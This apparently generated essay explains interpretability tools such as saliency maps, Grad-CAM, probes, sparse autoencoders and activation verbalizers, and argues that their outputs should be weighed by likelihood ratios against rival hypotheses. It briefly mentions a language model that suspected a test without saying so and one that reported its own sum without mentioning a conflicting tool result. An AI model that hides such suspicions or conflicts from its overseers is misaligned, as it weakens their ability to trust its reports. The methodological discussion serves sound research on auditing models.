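# Judging interpretability evidence by how well it separates rival hypotheses

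## Interpretability tools and the claims they are used to support

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their answers. Its tools take a network, usually with one input, and return something a person can look at or read, such as a heat map laid over a photograph, a score, a list of labelled features, a wiring diagram or a paragraph of English. Researchers have used such results to argue that an image classifier had picked up a gender stereotype, and that a language model suspected a test without mentioning it. On one view, a result supports a claim about a network only to the extent that the result is more probable if the claim is true than if some rival claim is true, regardless of how convincing the result looks.

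### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. To process a photograph, it takes the list of pixel values, multiplies it by a table of numbers, adds some constants, and applies a simple function to each result (a common choice turns every negative number into zero). That makes one layer. The next layer does the same to the new list, with a table of its own. For two layers, the general formula that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* shrinks to

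$$f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $x$ is the input, $\phi$ the simple function, and $W$ and $b$ the tables and constants. The tables and constants together are the network's weights. Training adjusts them over many examples until the network's answers come close to the right ones, and after that they stay put. Activations are the numbers in between, such as $\phi(W_1 x + b_1)$, and they come out different for every input. Each position in such a list is a neuron.

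A classifier is a network whose last layer produces a number, called the class score, for each category. The category with the highest score is the prediction. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, so their activations roughly preserve where things are in it. A language model does a similar calculation on text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a list of activations for each token at each layer, and ends with a score for every token that could come next.

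Researchers can read all of these numbers. They can record, silence or stimulate each neuron, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out (Anthropic is the AI company behind the Claude models). Working out what the numbers mean is harder. The same article describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and one in an older vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

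### What goes in, what comes out, what people conclude

Gradient saliency is one of the earliest tools for image classifiers and dates back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). The user supplies a network, an image and a class such as "dog". The tool computes how much the class score would move if each pixel changed by a tiny amount, then draws a saliency map in which the most influential pixels are brightest. Simonyan and colleagues expected those pixels to lie on the object, and this held often enough that they could use the maps to draw boxes around objects, even though the network was trained without any boxes. People usually conclude that the bright pixels are the ones the network used. This goes further than the calculation, which only measures the effect of small changes. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the standard counterexample,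 in which a neuron has reached its limit, so its gradient is zero and an input that mattered a good deal can appear dark.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the same three ingredients but carry the gradient back only to the last convolutional layer. They use the gradient to weight that layer's activations by their importance to the chosen class. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 for the networks they used, which the software stretches over the photograph as a soft coloured blob. They describe the blob as "where the model has to look to make the particular decision".

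To train a probe, a researcher runs many labelled inputs through the network, for example words tagged as nouns or verbs, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small separate classifier to predict the labels from them. If the classifier is accurate, people conclude that the network has learned the property, and sometimes that the network relies on it. Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers* that high accuracy shows only a correlation between the activations and the property. He describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which a probe could learn to predict a property even though it had the same value in every example used to train the network, and so couldn't help with the network's task.

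Probes need somebody to choose the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not. An SAE is a separate network that takes the list of activations $h$, turns it into a much longer code $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds $h$ from that code. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) writes the two steps as

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

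Training pushes the copy $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ while keeping few entries of $z$ active. Each entry corresponds to one direction in activation space, called a feature. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 neurons yields more than 4,000 features. A person or a language model reads the inputs that activate a feature most and writes a label for it. Researchers usually then claim that the feature represents the labelled concept inside the network. They often make a causal claim as well. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presents features as a finer-grained way to pinpoint what causes a given behaviour.

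A circuit is a set of internal components, with the links between them, that supposedly carries out one computation. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. To find out why, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram that uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to the model's answer. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature, already active on the original question, contributed more than an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's reply. They concluded that the model had worked out the sum before calling the tool and then reported its own result.

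The newest of these tools is the activation verbalizer, a language model that receives another model's activations and writes text about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) describes two ways to make one. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the verbalizer's processing of a prompt, and needs no extra training if the two models are the same. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) also trains on questions, but draws them from a wider range of tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead pair the verbalizer with a second model that turns the text back into activations, and reward the pair for reconstructing the originals. Readers take the text as a report of what the model being studied represents, including things it never writes in its answer,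 such as a suspicion that someone is testing it.

### Output and explanation

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog", and the Grad-CAM map covers the dog. A reader concludes that the network recognises dogs by their shape. The map is the output: a grid of numbers with colours on it. The sentence about shape is the explanation, a claim about the network, and the reader supplied it. Nothing in the grid refers to shape. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) draws the line in the same place, holding that the evidence a tool returns "has no inherent meaning" until somebody interprets it. (Usage varies. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reserve "explanation" for the tool's procedure and call the heat map the "explanans".)

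The dog's fur occupies the same pixels as its shape, and the hypothesis that networks classify by surface texture is a serious rival. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures that combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another. Shown a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50, a standard network, ranked "Indian elephant" first, at 63.9%. Across all the pictures where its answer matched either the shape or the texture, it followed texture 77.9% of the time, while human observers followed shape 95.9% of the time.

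Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that these pictures also spread the texture over the background, and that the "texture" still contains bits of contour. They degraded one cue at a time instead. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. It kept only 28% with a finer grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a paw. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture both contribute to accuracy in a family of models trained on captioned images. So the answer probably depends on the network, and "shape" is too vague because it covers both overall outlines and local shapes.

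All of these researchers altered the images and checked how the predictions changed. A heat map could not have settled their dispute, because outline, ears and fur sit in the same part of the picture, so a map that highlights the dog fits every account. A heat map can still help test whether a network relies on the background. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. A working heat map for such a network should highlight the snow, so a map centred on the dog is evidence against the background account.

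Even that much depends on the tool working. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, a network classified a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound", but the Grad-CAM map marks the book and leaves out the dog. The network may have responded to something around the book, or the tool may have put the importance in the wrong place. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person looking at a strange heat map cannot tell whether the model or the tool is flawed. A sensible-looking map is no safer, since a faulty tool can produce one for a faulty network.

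### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards for judging an explanation that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a human reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator can be trained on explanations people wrote and then used to explain another model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right because they imitate human ones, but nothing in the training ties them to the model being explained. The paper's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

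An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, but a tool's output shows the reader only the explanation. To check the match, the reader would have to know what the network computes, and would then not need the tool. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings. They are just as wary of tests that measure how much explanations improve people's decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

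Verbalizers illustrate the difficulty clearly because their outputs are so fluent. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated the claim that the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a fitting source that the passage never mentions. A reader can catch that mistake by looking at the passage, but can't check a sentence about what the model was planning or suspecting in the same way. Training improves a score for how well the activations can be reconstructed from the verbalizer's text, but this score is also a poor guide to whether the text is accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, reports training two verbalizers on a small model, one of which started from deliberately false descriptions. Its text allowed 68% of the variance in the activations to be reconstructed, against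 70% for the other's, though a grader judged 99.3% of its statements wrong about the passage. Only 7.6% of the normally trained verbalizer's statements were right, and Anthropic's larger one does much better, so the exact figures may not carry over.

An explanation can also fail when the output is good. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers credit highlighted words with the role those words would play in a person's reasoning. Similarly, people recognize dogs by their shape, so a reader of the dog map takes a mark on the dog to mean that the model used its shape.

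Evidence of faithfulness has to come from changing the network or its input. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each image, recorded how far the class score changed, and compared the result with their heat maps. The rank correlation for Grad-CAM was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method with sharper pictures. Any explanation simplifies, so it will go wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to establish whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

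The gender stereotype example shows that how well a result supports an explanation can depend on how the explanation is worded. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The search had returned 78% men for "doctor" and 93% women for "nurse", and when the researchers added women doctors and men nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. The rise is good evidence that the first network had relied on some cue to gender, but poor evidence that the cue was the face, since rebalancing would have helped just as much if the network had relied on clothes. The maps are the only evidence for the face in particular. The likelihood ratio measures which claim a result supports and how strongly. Applying it to any of the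 tools described above starts with asking whether the output would have looked different if the explanation were false.

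## The likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence

Whether an output would have looked different if the explanation were false is a question about two probabilities, and Bayes' rule shows how to combine them. Let $H$ be the explanation, $H'$ a rival hypothesis and $E$ the output. The probability that $H$ is true and the tool returns $E$ equals the probability of $H$ times the probability of $E$ given $H$. It also equals the probability of $E$ times the probability of $H$ given $E$. Setting the two products equal and dividing by $P(E)$ gives Bayes' rule:

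$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

The same equation holds for $H'$. Dividing one by the other removes $P(E)$, which is usually the hardest term to estimate, and leaves the odds form:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H' \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(H')} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid H')}$$

The left side is the odds of $H$ against $H'$ after seeing the output, and the first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It divides the likelihood of $H$, which is the probability of the output if $H$ is true, by the likelihood of $H'$. A ratio above 1 favours $H$, a ratio below 1 favours $H'$, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

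Alan Turing used this ratio for codebreaking in 1941 and called it the factor in favour of a hypothesis, as his statistical assistant I. J. Good recalls in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979). Its logarithm is the weight of evidence:

$$W(H/H' : E) = \log \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid H')}$$

Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the log of the starting odds plus the weight of evidence gives the log of the final odds. Turing measured weight of evidence in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of about 5 to 4 is one deciban, a ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, a ratio of 10 is 10 decibans, and a ratio of 20 is about 13. Good thought that the smallest change in evidence human intuition can detect is about a deciban or half a deciban.

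Other measures are possible, such as the rise in the probability of $H$. Good argues against them in *Weight of Evidence*. He assumes that the weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and that the final probability should depend only on the weight and the starting probability. The weight must then increase with the likelihood ratio, and it must be the logarithm of that ratio if the weights of successive pieces of evidence are to add up. The rise in probability does not always increase with the likelihood ratio. It is the same for a move from 1/2 to 3/4 as for a move from 3/4 to 1, although only the second ends in certainty.

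### A dog in the snow

Suppose a classifier assigns the label "dog" to a photograph of a dog standing in snow. An engineer wants to know whether the network uses the dog or the snow. The engineer tries a heat map, then pastes the dog onto a different background to see whether the label changes. The likelihoods below are invented.

| Result | If the network uses the dog | If it uses the snow | Likelihood ratio, dog over snow | Weight in decibans |
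|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map lands on the dog | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | +0.5 |
| Heat map lands elsewhere | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Prediction survives the new background | 90% | 15% | 6 | +7.8 |
| Prediction changes | 10% | 85% | 0.12 | −9.3 |

The heat map lands on the dog in 90% of the networks that use the dog, but also in 80% of the networks that use the snow, perhaps because it tends to mark whatever is large and central. If the engineer starts at even odds, a map on the dog moves the odds to 1.125 to 1 in favor of the dog hypothesis, a probability of 53%. That is half a deciban, about the smallest change in evidence that Good thought people could perceive. If the prediction stays the same when the background changes, even odds become 6 to 1, or 86%. Both results have a likelihood of 90% under the dog hypothesis, so the difference comes from their likelihoods under the snow hypothesis,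 which are 80% for the heat map and 15% for the background test.

The engineer would learn more from a heat map that misses the dog than from one that hits it, because a miss halves the odds and lowers the probability to 33%. A miss is also the less likely result under either hypothesis.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. An engineer who knows that nearly all the training photographs of dogs had snow in them might begin with a 10% probability that the network relies on the dog. After the prediction stays the same against the new background, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. Two engineers can therefore agree on the strength of the evidence and still disagree about the network because they started with different odds.

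### Evidence for one hypothesis over another

The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the general principle in 1965 and called it the law of likelihood. As the philosopher Deborah Mayo states it in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), data are better evidence for one hypothesis than for another if they are more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how much better. The statistician Richard Royall built an account of evidence on this law, and the philosopher Elliott Sober takes a similar view. Royall separates three questions that people often confuse: what to believe after an observation, what to do, and how to interpret the observation as evidence for one hypothesis against another. The likelihood ratio applies only to the third.

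Royall accepts the awkward consequence that an output can be good evidence for an explanation only relative to a rival explanation. In the example, the ratio of 6 favours the dog over the snow. But suppose the engineer meant that the network responds to the dog's outline, and a colleague suggests that it responds to the texture of the fur. Pasting the dog onto a beach keeps both, so the prediction should stay the same about equally often under either explanation, and the ratio between them is about 1. Because a test can be strong against one rival and useless against another, a claim of "strong evidence" is incomplete until it names the rival.

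A hypothesis can also have a high likelihood without being probable, though the two are easy to confuse. In one of Mayo's examples, a stock tipster sends out a letter in which every recommended share has gone up. Given this record, the hypothesis that the tipster's method always picks winners has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible. Few people would conclude that the method is infallible, because the tipster may have chosen the shares after they rose.

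### Repeated outputs and background evidence

Ten heat maps that each have a ratio of 1.125 have a combined ratio of $1.125^{10}$, or about 3.2, only if the maps are independent given each hypothesis. That combined ratio would take even odds to 76%. Independence requires, for example, that if we already know the network uses the snow, seeing where one map landed doesn't help us predict where the next will land. The post *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* uses medical tests to show how independence can fail. A sick patient who gets a false negative on a rapid test will probably get another from the same kind of test, so the sensible follow-up is a different kind.

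Heat maps of the same photograph are likely to behave like the rapid test. If a tool marks the dog because the dog is large and central, a close variant of that tool will probably mark it for the same reason. The correct calculation takes each output given the ones before it:

$$W(H/H' : E_1, E_2) = W(H/H' : E_1) + W(H/H' : E_2 \mid E_1)$$

Suppose that when the earlier maps all highlight the dog, the next one also does in 98% of networks that use the dog and 97% of those that use the snow. Each extra map then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. The ten maps together have a ratio of 1.23, which gives a final probability of 55% that the network uses the dog. If the later maps always agree with the first, they add no evidence. Using ten different photographs would help, but less than it might seem if the dog is in the middle of every photograph.

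Earlier outputs are one kind of background evidence, which is whatever the reader knows before seeing the current output. Good writes it as $G$ and conditions every probability on it, so the likelihoods become $P(E \mid H, G)$ and $P(E \mid H', G)$. Background evidence can change the starting odds, as the snowy training photographs did. It can also change the likelihood ratio, so the same tool can provide strong evidence on one photograph and little on another. If the engineer can see that the dog fills nearly the whole frame, a map that highlights the dog is close to certain under both hypotheses and is almost no evidence for either. If the dog is a small figure in the corner of a snowfield, the same map might be four times as probable if the network uses the dog as it is under the rival hypothesis.

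In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) also use the rule for adding dependent evidence, but they present the weight of evidence as an explanation of a model's prediction. Their hypotheses are the classes the model chooses between, and their evidence is the input. In their illustration, a fever roughly doubles the odds that a patient has flu, so it has a weight of log 2 in favour of flu. For a model with many classes, they rule out groups of classes one step at a time and report how much each group of input features contributed. They chose this form because people tend to explain why one thing happened instead of another.

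Their hypotheses are about the patient, whereas those in the dog example are about the network. Applied to the photograph, their method might report that the fur counts strongly for "dog" over "wolf". How strongly this report supports the hypothesis that the network relies on fur rather than snow depends on how probable the report is under each hypothesis, not on how much weight it gives the fur.

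### Choosing an experiment in advance

Before running a test, the engineer doesn't know which result will come up. But it is possible to average the weight of evidence over the results, using their probabilities under the hypothesis assumed to be true. If $p_i$ is the probability of result $i$ under that hypothesis and $q_i$ its probability under the rival, the expected weight is

$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

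Turing used this quantity to judge a codebreaking procedure before anyone carried it out. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every possible result has a ratio of 1. So evidence favours the true hypothesis on average, although a single result may favour a false one.

If the network uses the dog, the sum for the heat map is $0.9 \times 0.51 - 0.1 \times 3.01$, or about 0.16 decibans. The sum for the new background is $0.9 \times 7.78 - 0.1 \times 9.29$, or about 6.1 decibans. On average, one background replacement therefore gives as much evidence as about 38 heat maps, even if the heat maps were fully independent. If the network uses the snow, the figures are 0.19 and 6.7 decibans in favour of the snow, so the comparison is similar. The engineer can calculate this before running either tool.

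The weight of evidence from an experiment can vary widely around its average. Good describes a case in which the weight follows a bell curve with a mean of 16 decibans, a likelihood ratio of 40. The experiment still has a one in six chance of yielding less than 4 decibans, a ratio of only 2.5, and a one in 740 chance of favouring the wrong hypothesis by more than 100 to 1.

Expected weight also ignores the resources a test uses and the harm of acting on a mistake. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces a line of work that accounts for both. David Blackwell compared experiments by how far they reduce expected loss, Dennis Lindley measured them by expected information, and Morris DeGroot extended the idea to arbitrary losses. Good himself compares weight of evidence to money, which is a useful but inexact substitute for what people want.

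### The unlisted explanation

Instead of the dog or the snow, a network might respond to a collar, a camera artefact or something nobody has thought of, and it is hard to assign a likelihood to "something else". The statistician George Barnard raised this problem with the Bayesian Leonard Savage at a 1959 meeting, in remarks reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Barnard said that probabilities have to add up to one over all the possibilities, and that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data.

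This objection doesn't affect the ratio between two stated hypotheses. If the prediction stays the same when the background changes, the odds of dog over snow rise sixfold, whatever else might be true. But the ratio doesn't give the engineer a firm probability that the network uses the dog. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, propose that Bayesians include an explicit catch-all hypothesis so that they don't assume the truth is already on their list.

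Even without a likelihood for the catch-all, the engineer can calculate how much it could change the result. Suppose the starting probabilities are 45% for the dog, 45% for the snow and 10% for something else. The catch-all's likelihood must lie between 0 and 1, so if the prediction stays the same with the new background, the probability of the dog is between 71% and 86%. If the catch-all instead starts at 50% and the other two split the rest equally, the range is 30% to 86%. The objection is therefore serious for a system that people barely understand, but much less so for a familiar one.

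The remedy is to list specific rivals separately from the catch-all hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors add to the list of possible causes of a patient's symptoms. "Some unknown disease" then covers only the remaining possibilities. Similarly, an engineer who thinks of the collar can list it as a separate hypothesis, then crop out the collar to test it.

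### Guessed likelihoods

The percentages in the dog example are invented, and those in real arguments about networks often have little more basis. The LessWrong post on Bayesian updating acknowledges that the choice of ratios is largely subjective. It mainly warns that people may remember several gut judgments that agreed without noticing that they were the same judgment repeated. Good is more optimistic. He thinks that in legal cases people can judge the ratio more easily than the two probabilities, which are often tiny, and he allows ranges in place of exact numbers.

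Putting a range on each likelihood shows how much errors in the guesses matter. If each likelihood in the dog example could be off by up to five percentage points, the heat map's ratio could be anywhere from 1 (85% under both hypotheses) to 1.27 (95% against 75%), so the engineer can't be sure that a map highlighting the dog is evidence at all. The ratio for the new background test could be anywhere from 4.25 to 9.5, which would raise a probability of 50% to between 81% and 90%. Rough guesses are therefore enough to show that the second test is worth running and that the first gives little evidence at best. When researchers need a more precise ratio, they can estimate it by running the tool on networks in which they have planted a known mechanism.

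Hacking came to doubt whether even an exact ratio has a fixed meaning. In a 1972 review he imagined capturing an enemy tank with serial number 2176, when numbering is known to start at 1. Capturing that tank is 1.38 times as probable if the enemy made 2,176 tanks as if it made 3,000, so the first hypothesis is better supported. He saw no reason to think that a ratio of 1.38 from an ordinary measurement with normally distributed errors would mean the same degree of support. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) agrees that this is a problem but argues that proper calibration can solve it. The problem is smaller for someone who uses Bayes' rule, because a ratio of 1.38 multiplies the odds by 1.38 in either case.

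### The reader who could do the sum

A heat map is the result of a fixed calculation. Someone with the weights, the photograph and unlimited time could work out the map before the tool ran, so seeing it would tell them nothing. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a theorem of this kind. They consider an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of information and true state occurs, and who always chooses the action with the best expected payoff. Let $X$ be the input features, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction and $Z$ the output of an interpretability tool computed from them. If $R$ is the expected payoff given the information in its subscript, then

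$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The proof relies on a theorem of Blackwell's, by which anything computed from a piece of information is at most as informative as the original. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, calls such outputs "garblings" of what a rational agent already has. Replacing one interpretability method with another therefore leaves the best possible performance unchanged.

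The same argument applies to claims about the network. If the background evidence includes the weights and the input, and the reader can carry out any calculation, the output has probability 1 under every hypothesis that is still open. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so no heat map, probe or circuit is evidence for one hypothesis over another.

The ratio must therefore apply to a reader who can't do the computation, and no reader of a large network can. Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about decisions, since anyone who offers people an explanation assumes that they aren't ideal reasoners. The figures in the dog example suit such a reader, because an engineer who can't work out the mechanism from the weights can still know how often the map highlights the dog in networks that use the dog. The drawback is that the ratio depends on what the reader already knows. An output that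 is strong evidence for a newcomer may provide no evidence to a colleague who has already traced the circuit.

Guo and colleagues also measure how much information can improve a decision. In one example, a doctor with a chest X-ray and other patient data must decide whether to order a biopsy. An ideal agent using all the data has an expected payoff about 0.12 (roughly 25%) higher than one who knows only how common the disease is. They then give the agent only the output of one of four explanation methods. Showing a similar or contrasting patient works better than LIME or SHAP, two popular methods that score the importance of input features, but all four methods produce much smaller gains than the full data.

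An explanation can improve people's decisions without supporting a claim about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights content words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong. This system would do very well by the decision standard, because its highlights are strong evidence about whether the model is right. But it picks the particular words at random, so the highlights are equally likely under any two accounts of which words the model used, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

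### Severe testing

Mayo rejects the likelihood ratio as a standard of evidence and proposes severity instead. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Mayo's minimal requirement in *Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2018) is that data agreeing with a claim do not support it if the method was practically certain to find agreement and had little chance of exposing a flaw. Mayo calls such cases "bad evidence, no test".

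Both standards lead to the same conclusion in the dog and snow example. If the network uses the snow, the heat map has only a 20% chance of exposing the error by landing away from the dog, so it is a weak test. Replacing the background is a fairly severe test, because in that case it has an 85% chance of exposing the error by changing the prediction.

Royall and Mayo disagree about hypotheses invented after seeing the data. Royall gives the example of a shuffled deck whose top card turns out to be the ace of diamonds. The likelihood ratio favours the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds over the hypothesis of a normal deck by a factor of 52. Whatever card comes up, the ratio will favour some trick deck in this way, even when the deck is normal. Mayo therefore does not consider this a test at all. Royall replies that the card is strong evidence for that trick deck over a normal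 one, and that people resist this conclusion only because they rightly thought such a deck very improbable to begin with.

The same thing can happen with a heat map. Suppose the dog is divided into twenty parts and the left ear is brightest. If the network relied on that ear alone, the ear might be brightest 80% of the time. If it used the whole dog, each part might be brightest 5% of the time. The ratio is 16 in favour of the ear, but the nose would have had the same ratio if it had been brightest. It is fairer to compare "the whole dog" with "some single part", spreading the starting probability evenly over all twenty parts. The probability that the left ear is brightest is then 5% under both hypotheses, so the ratio falls to 1. The map is therefore no evidence that the network relies on only one part, though if it does, the map is evidence about which one.

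This is Royall's reply worked out in numbers, and it answers much of the complaint. Mayo further objects that a low starting probability misidentifies the problem. A hypothesis invented afterwards is often believable, but the procedure that produced it still had no chance of showing it to be wrong. The averaging also works only if the reader knows how many places the researcher looked, so somebody who sees one striking map, but not the forty dull ones that came before it, can't calculate the average.

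*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that the formal measure of severity does not converge as a sample grows unless the threshold for passing changes with the sample size. Ordinary significance tests, which in interpretability often take the form of p-values computed from null models, can also mislead when researchers don't specify a rival hypothesis. Good imagines drawing 90,000 times, with replacement, from an urn of 100 black and white balls, and getting black 45,300 times. If the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, a result at least this far from half has a probability of less than 5%, so a routine test rejects the even split. But the observed result is about 400 times less probable under the nearest rival, 51 black balls, than under the even split. Mayo's severe testing avoids this mistake because it also assesses how large a departure from the even split the data support.

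Fixing the hypotheses in advance gives both sides much of what they want. Savage showed that when an experimenter names two exact hypotheses beforehand, the chance of a ratio above $r$ in favour of the false one is less than $1/r$. For example, a ratio above 20 would favour the false hypothesis in less than 5% of experiments. The guarantee weakens as the number of hypotheses grows, and it does not cover a hypothesis that somebody forms after seeing the heat map.

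## Why a plausible explanation may be weak evidence

Researchers form many explanations this way, by looking at a heat map or a list of labelled features until a story suggests itself. If the story makes sense, it is tempting to believe it. The argument against doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Plausibility measures how well an output fits what the reader expects.
2. An output can fit those expectations whether or not the explanation is true.
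3. The strength of evidence depends on how much more probable the output is if the explanation is true than if a rival is true.
4. Plausibility alone therefore does not measure the strength of evidence.

Suppose one tool gives sensible-looking outputs for 95% of true explanations and 90% of false ones, while another gives them for 60% of true ones and 10% of false ones. A sensible-looking output has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 from the first tool and 6 from the second. The two outputs may look equally convincing, so studying them more closely won't show which is stronger evidence.

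### Where expectations come from

One objection to the first premise is that readers' expectations often rest on knowledge. People labelled the photographs that most image classifiers learn from, so the cues people use should often work for the classifiers too. Someone who has trained many classifiers has good reason to expect a dog classifier to rely on the dog in the photograph.

But the reader had that knowledge before seeing the output. Suppose an engineer is already 80% sure that a network uses the dog rather than the snow, and the heat map highlights the dog. With the ratio of 1.125 from the earlier example, the probability rises to 82%. The engineer may feel that the map has confirmed the explanation, but was nearly as confident before seeing it. Background knowledge belongs in the starting odds, and counting it again as evidence from the map makes the map seem like stronger evidence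 than it is.

### Outputs that look right either way

A tool may produce sensible-looking outputs even when the explanation they support is false, and whether it does is a factual question for each tool. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give a reason to expect this of gradient-based saliency maps. These maps tend to emphasise edges, which also catch the human eye, so a map can match what people notice in an image even if it reflects little about the network. Some maps hardly changed when researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that such methods gave "the answer we wanted to hear" whether or not it was true.

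In Leavitt and Morcos's other main example, researchers found a neuron in a language model whose activity tracked sentiment. When another team silenced the neuron, the model's ability to detect sentiment barely changed, even though the tracking had made it plausible that the model relied on the neuron. The activity would have tracked sentiment just as closely if the model had many other ways to detect it. Results for other networks vary. Leavitt and Morcos also cite a study in which silencing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than silencing less selective ones.

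Some tools do return odd-looking outputs when the expected explanation is false, as when a heat map for a husky classifier highlights snow. The second premise therefore doesn't make every plausible output weak evidence, but it does mean that someone has to find out how often the tool produces plausible outputs when the explanation is false.

### Collecting evidence about one hypothesis

People often fail to look for information that would separate rival hypotheses. In 1979 the psychologist Michael Doherty and three colleagues gave people two hypotheses and let them choose which statistics to see. Participants tended to ask for several figures about one hypothesis instead of the same figure for both. Doherty's group called this pseudodiagnosticity.

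A follow-up by Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, shows how the task works. Students had to judge which of two islands a pot came from, with equal starting odds. They made simulated phone calls, each of which revealed how common one characteristic was on one island. Doherty and colleagues hid these percentages under peel-off labels:

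| Characteristic | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handles | 52% | 58% |

Suppose the pot has a wide mouth and curved handles. A student who calls only Coral Island learns that most pots there have wide mouths and most have curved handles, and may conclude that the pot came from there. But both features are more common on Shell Island. If the features are independent, the probability that the pot came from Shell Island is 55%.

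The students worked through four such problems and learned the right answer after each one. After a correct answer, they almost always chose data the same way again. When there are only two islands, a student with no useful information will still be right about half the time, so lucky guesses can lead a student to keep using a bad method. A researcher could also keep using a bad method because the plausible explanations it produces sometimes turn out to be true.

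*Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited* (Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi, 2009) accepts the likelihood ratio as the standard but argues that the participants' choices were largely rational. In the usual version of the task, participants receive one percentage and may ask for only one more. Suppose they know that 80% of Coral pots have wide mouths, and that each of the other three percentages could equally well be anything from 0 to 100. Guessing Coral straight away gives a 62% chance of being right. Learning how many Shell pots have wide mouths raises this to 63%, but learning how many Coral pots have curved handles raises it to 68%.

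The second Coral figure is more useful because it is more likely to change the answer. It would favour Shell if it were below about 31%, whereas the Shell figure would have to exceed 80%. If the first percentage is 35% instead of 80%, the Shell figure becomes the better choice (66% against 62%). Crupi and colleagues report that most participants in one experiment switched to the figure for the rival hypothesis when the first figure was 35%, so the charge of irrationality is weaker than it first seemed.

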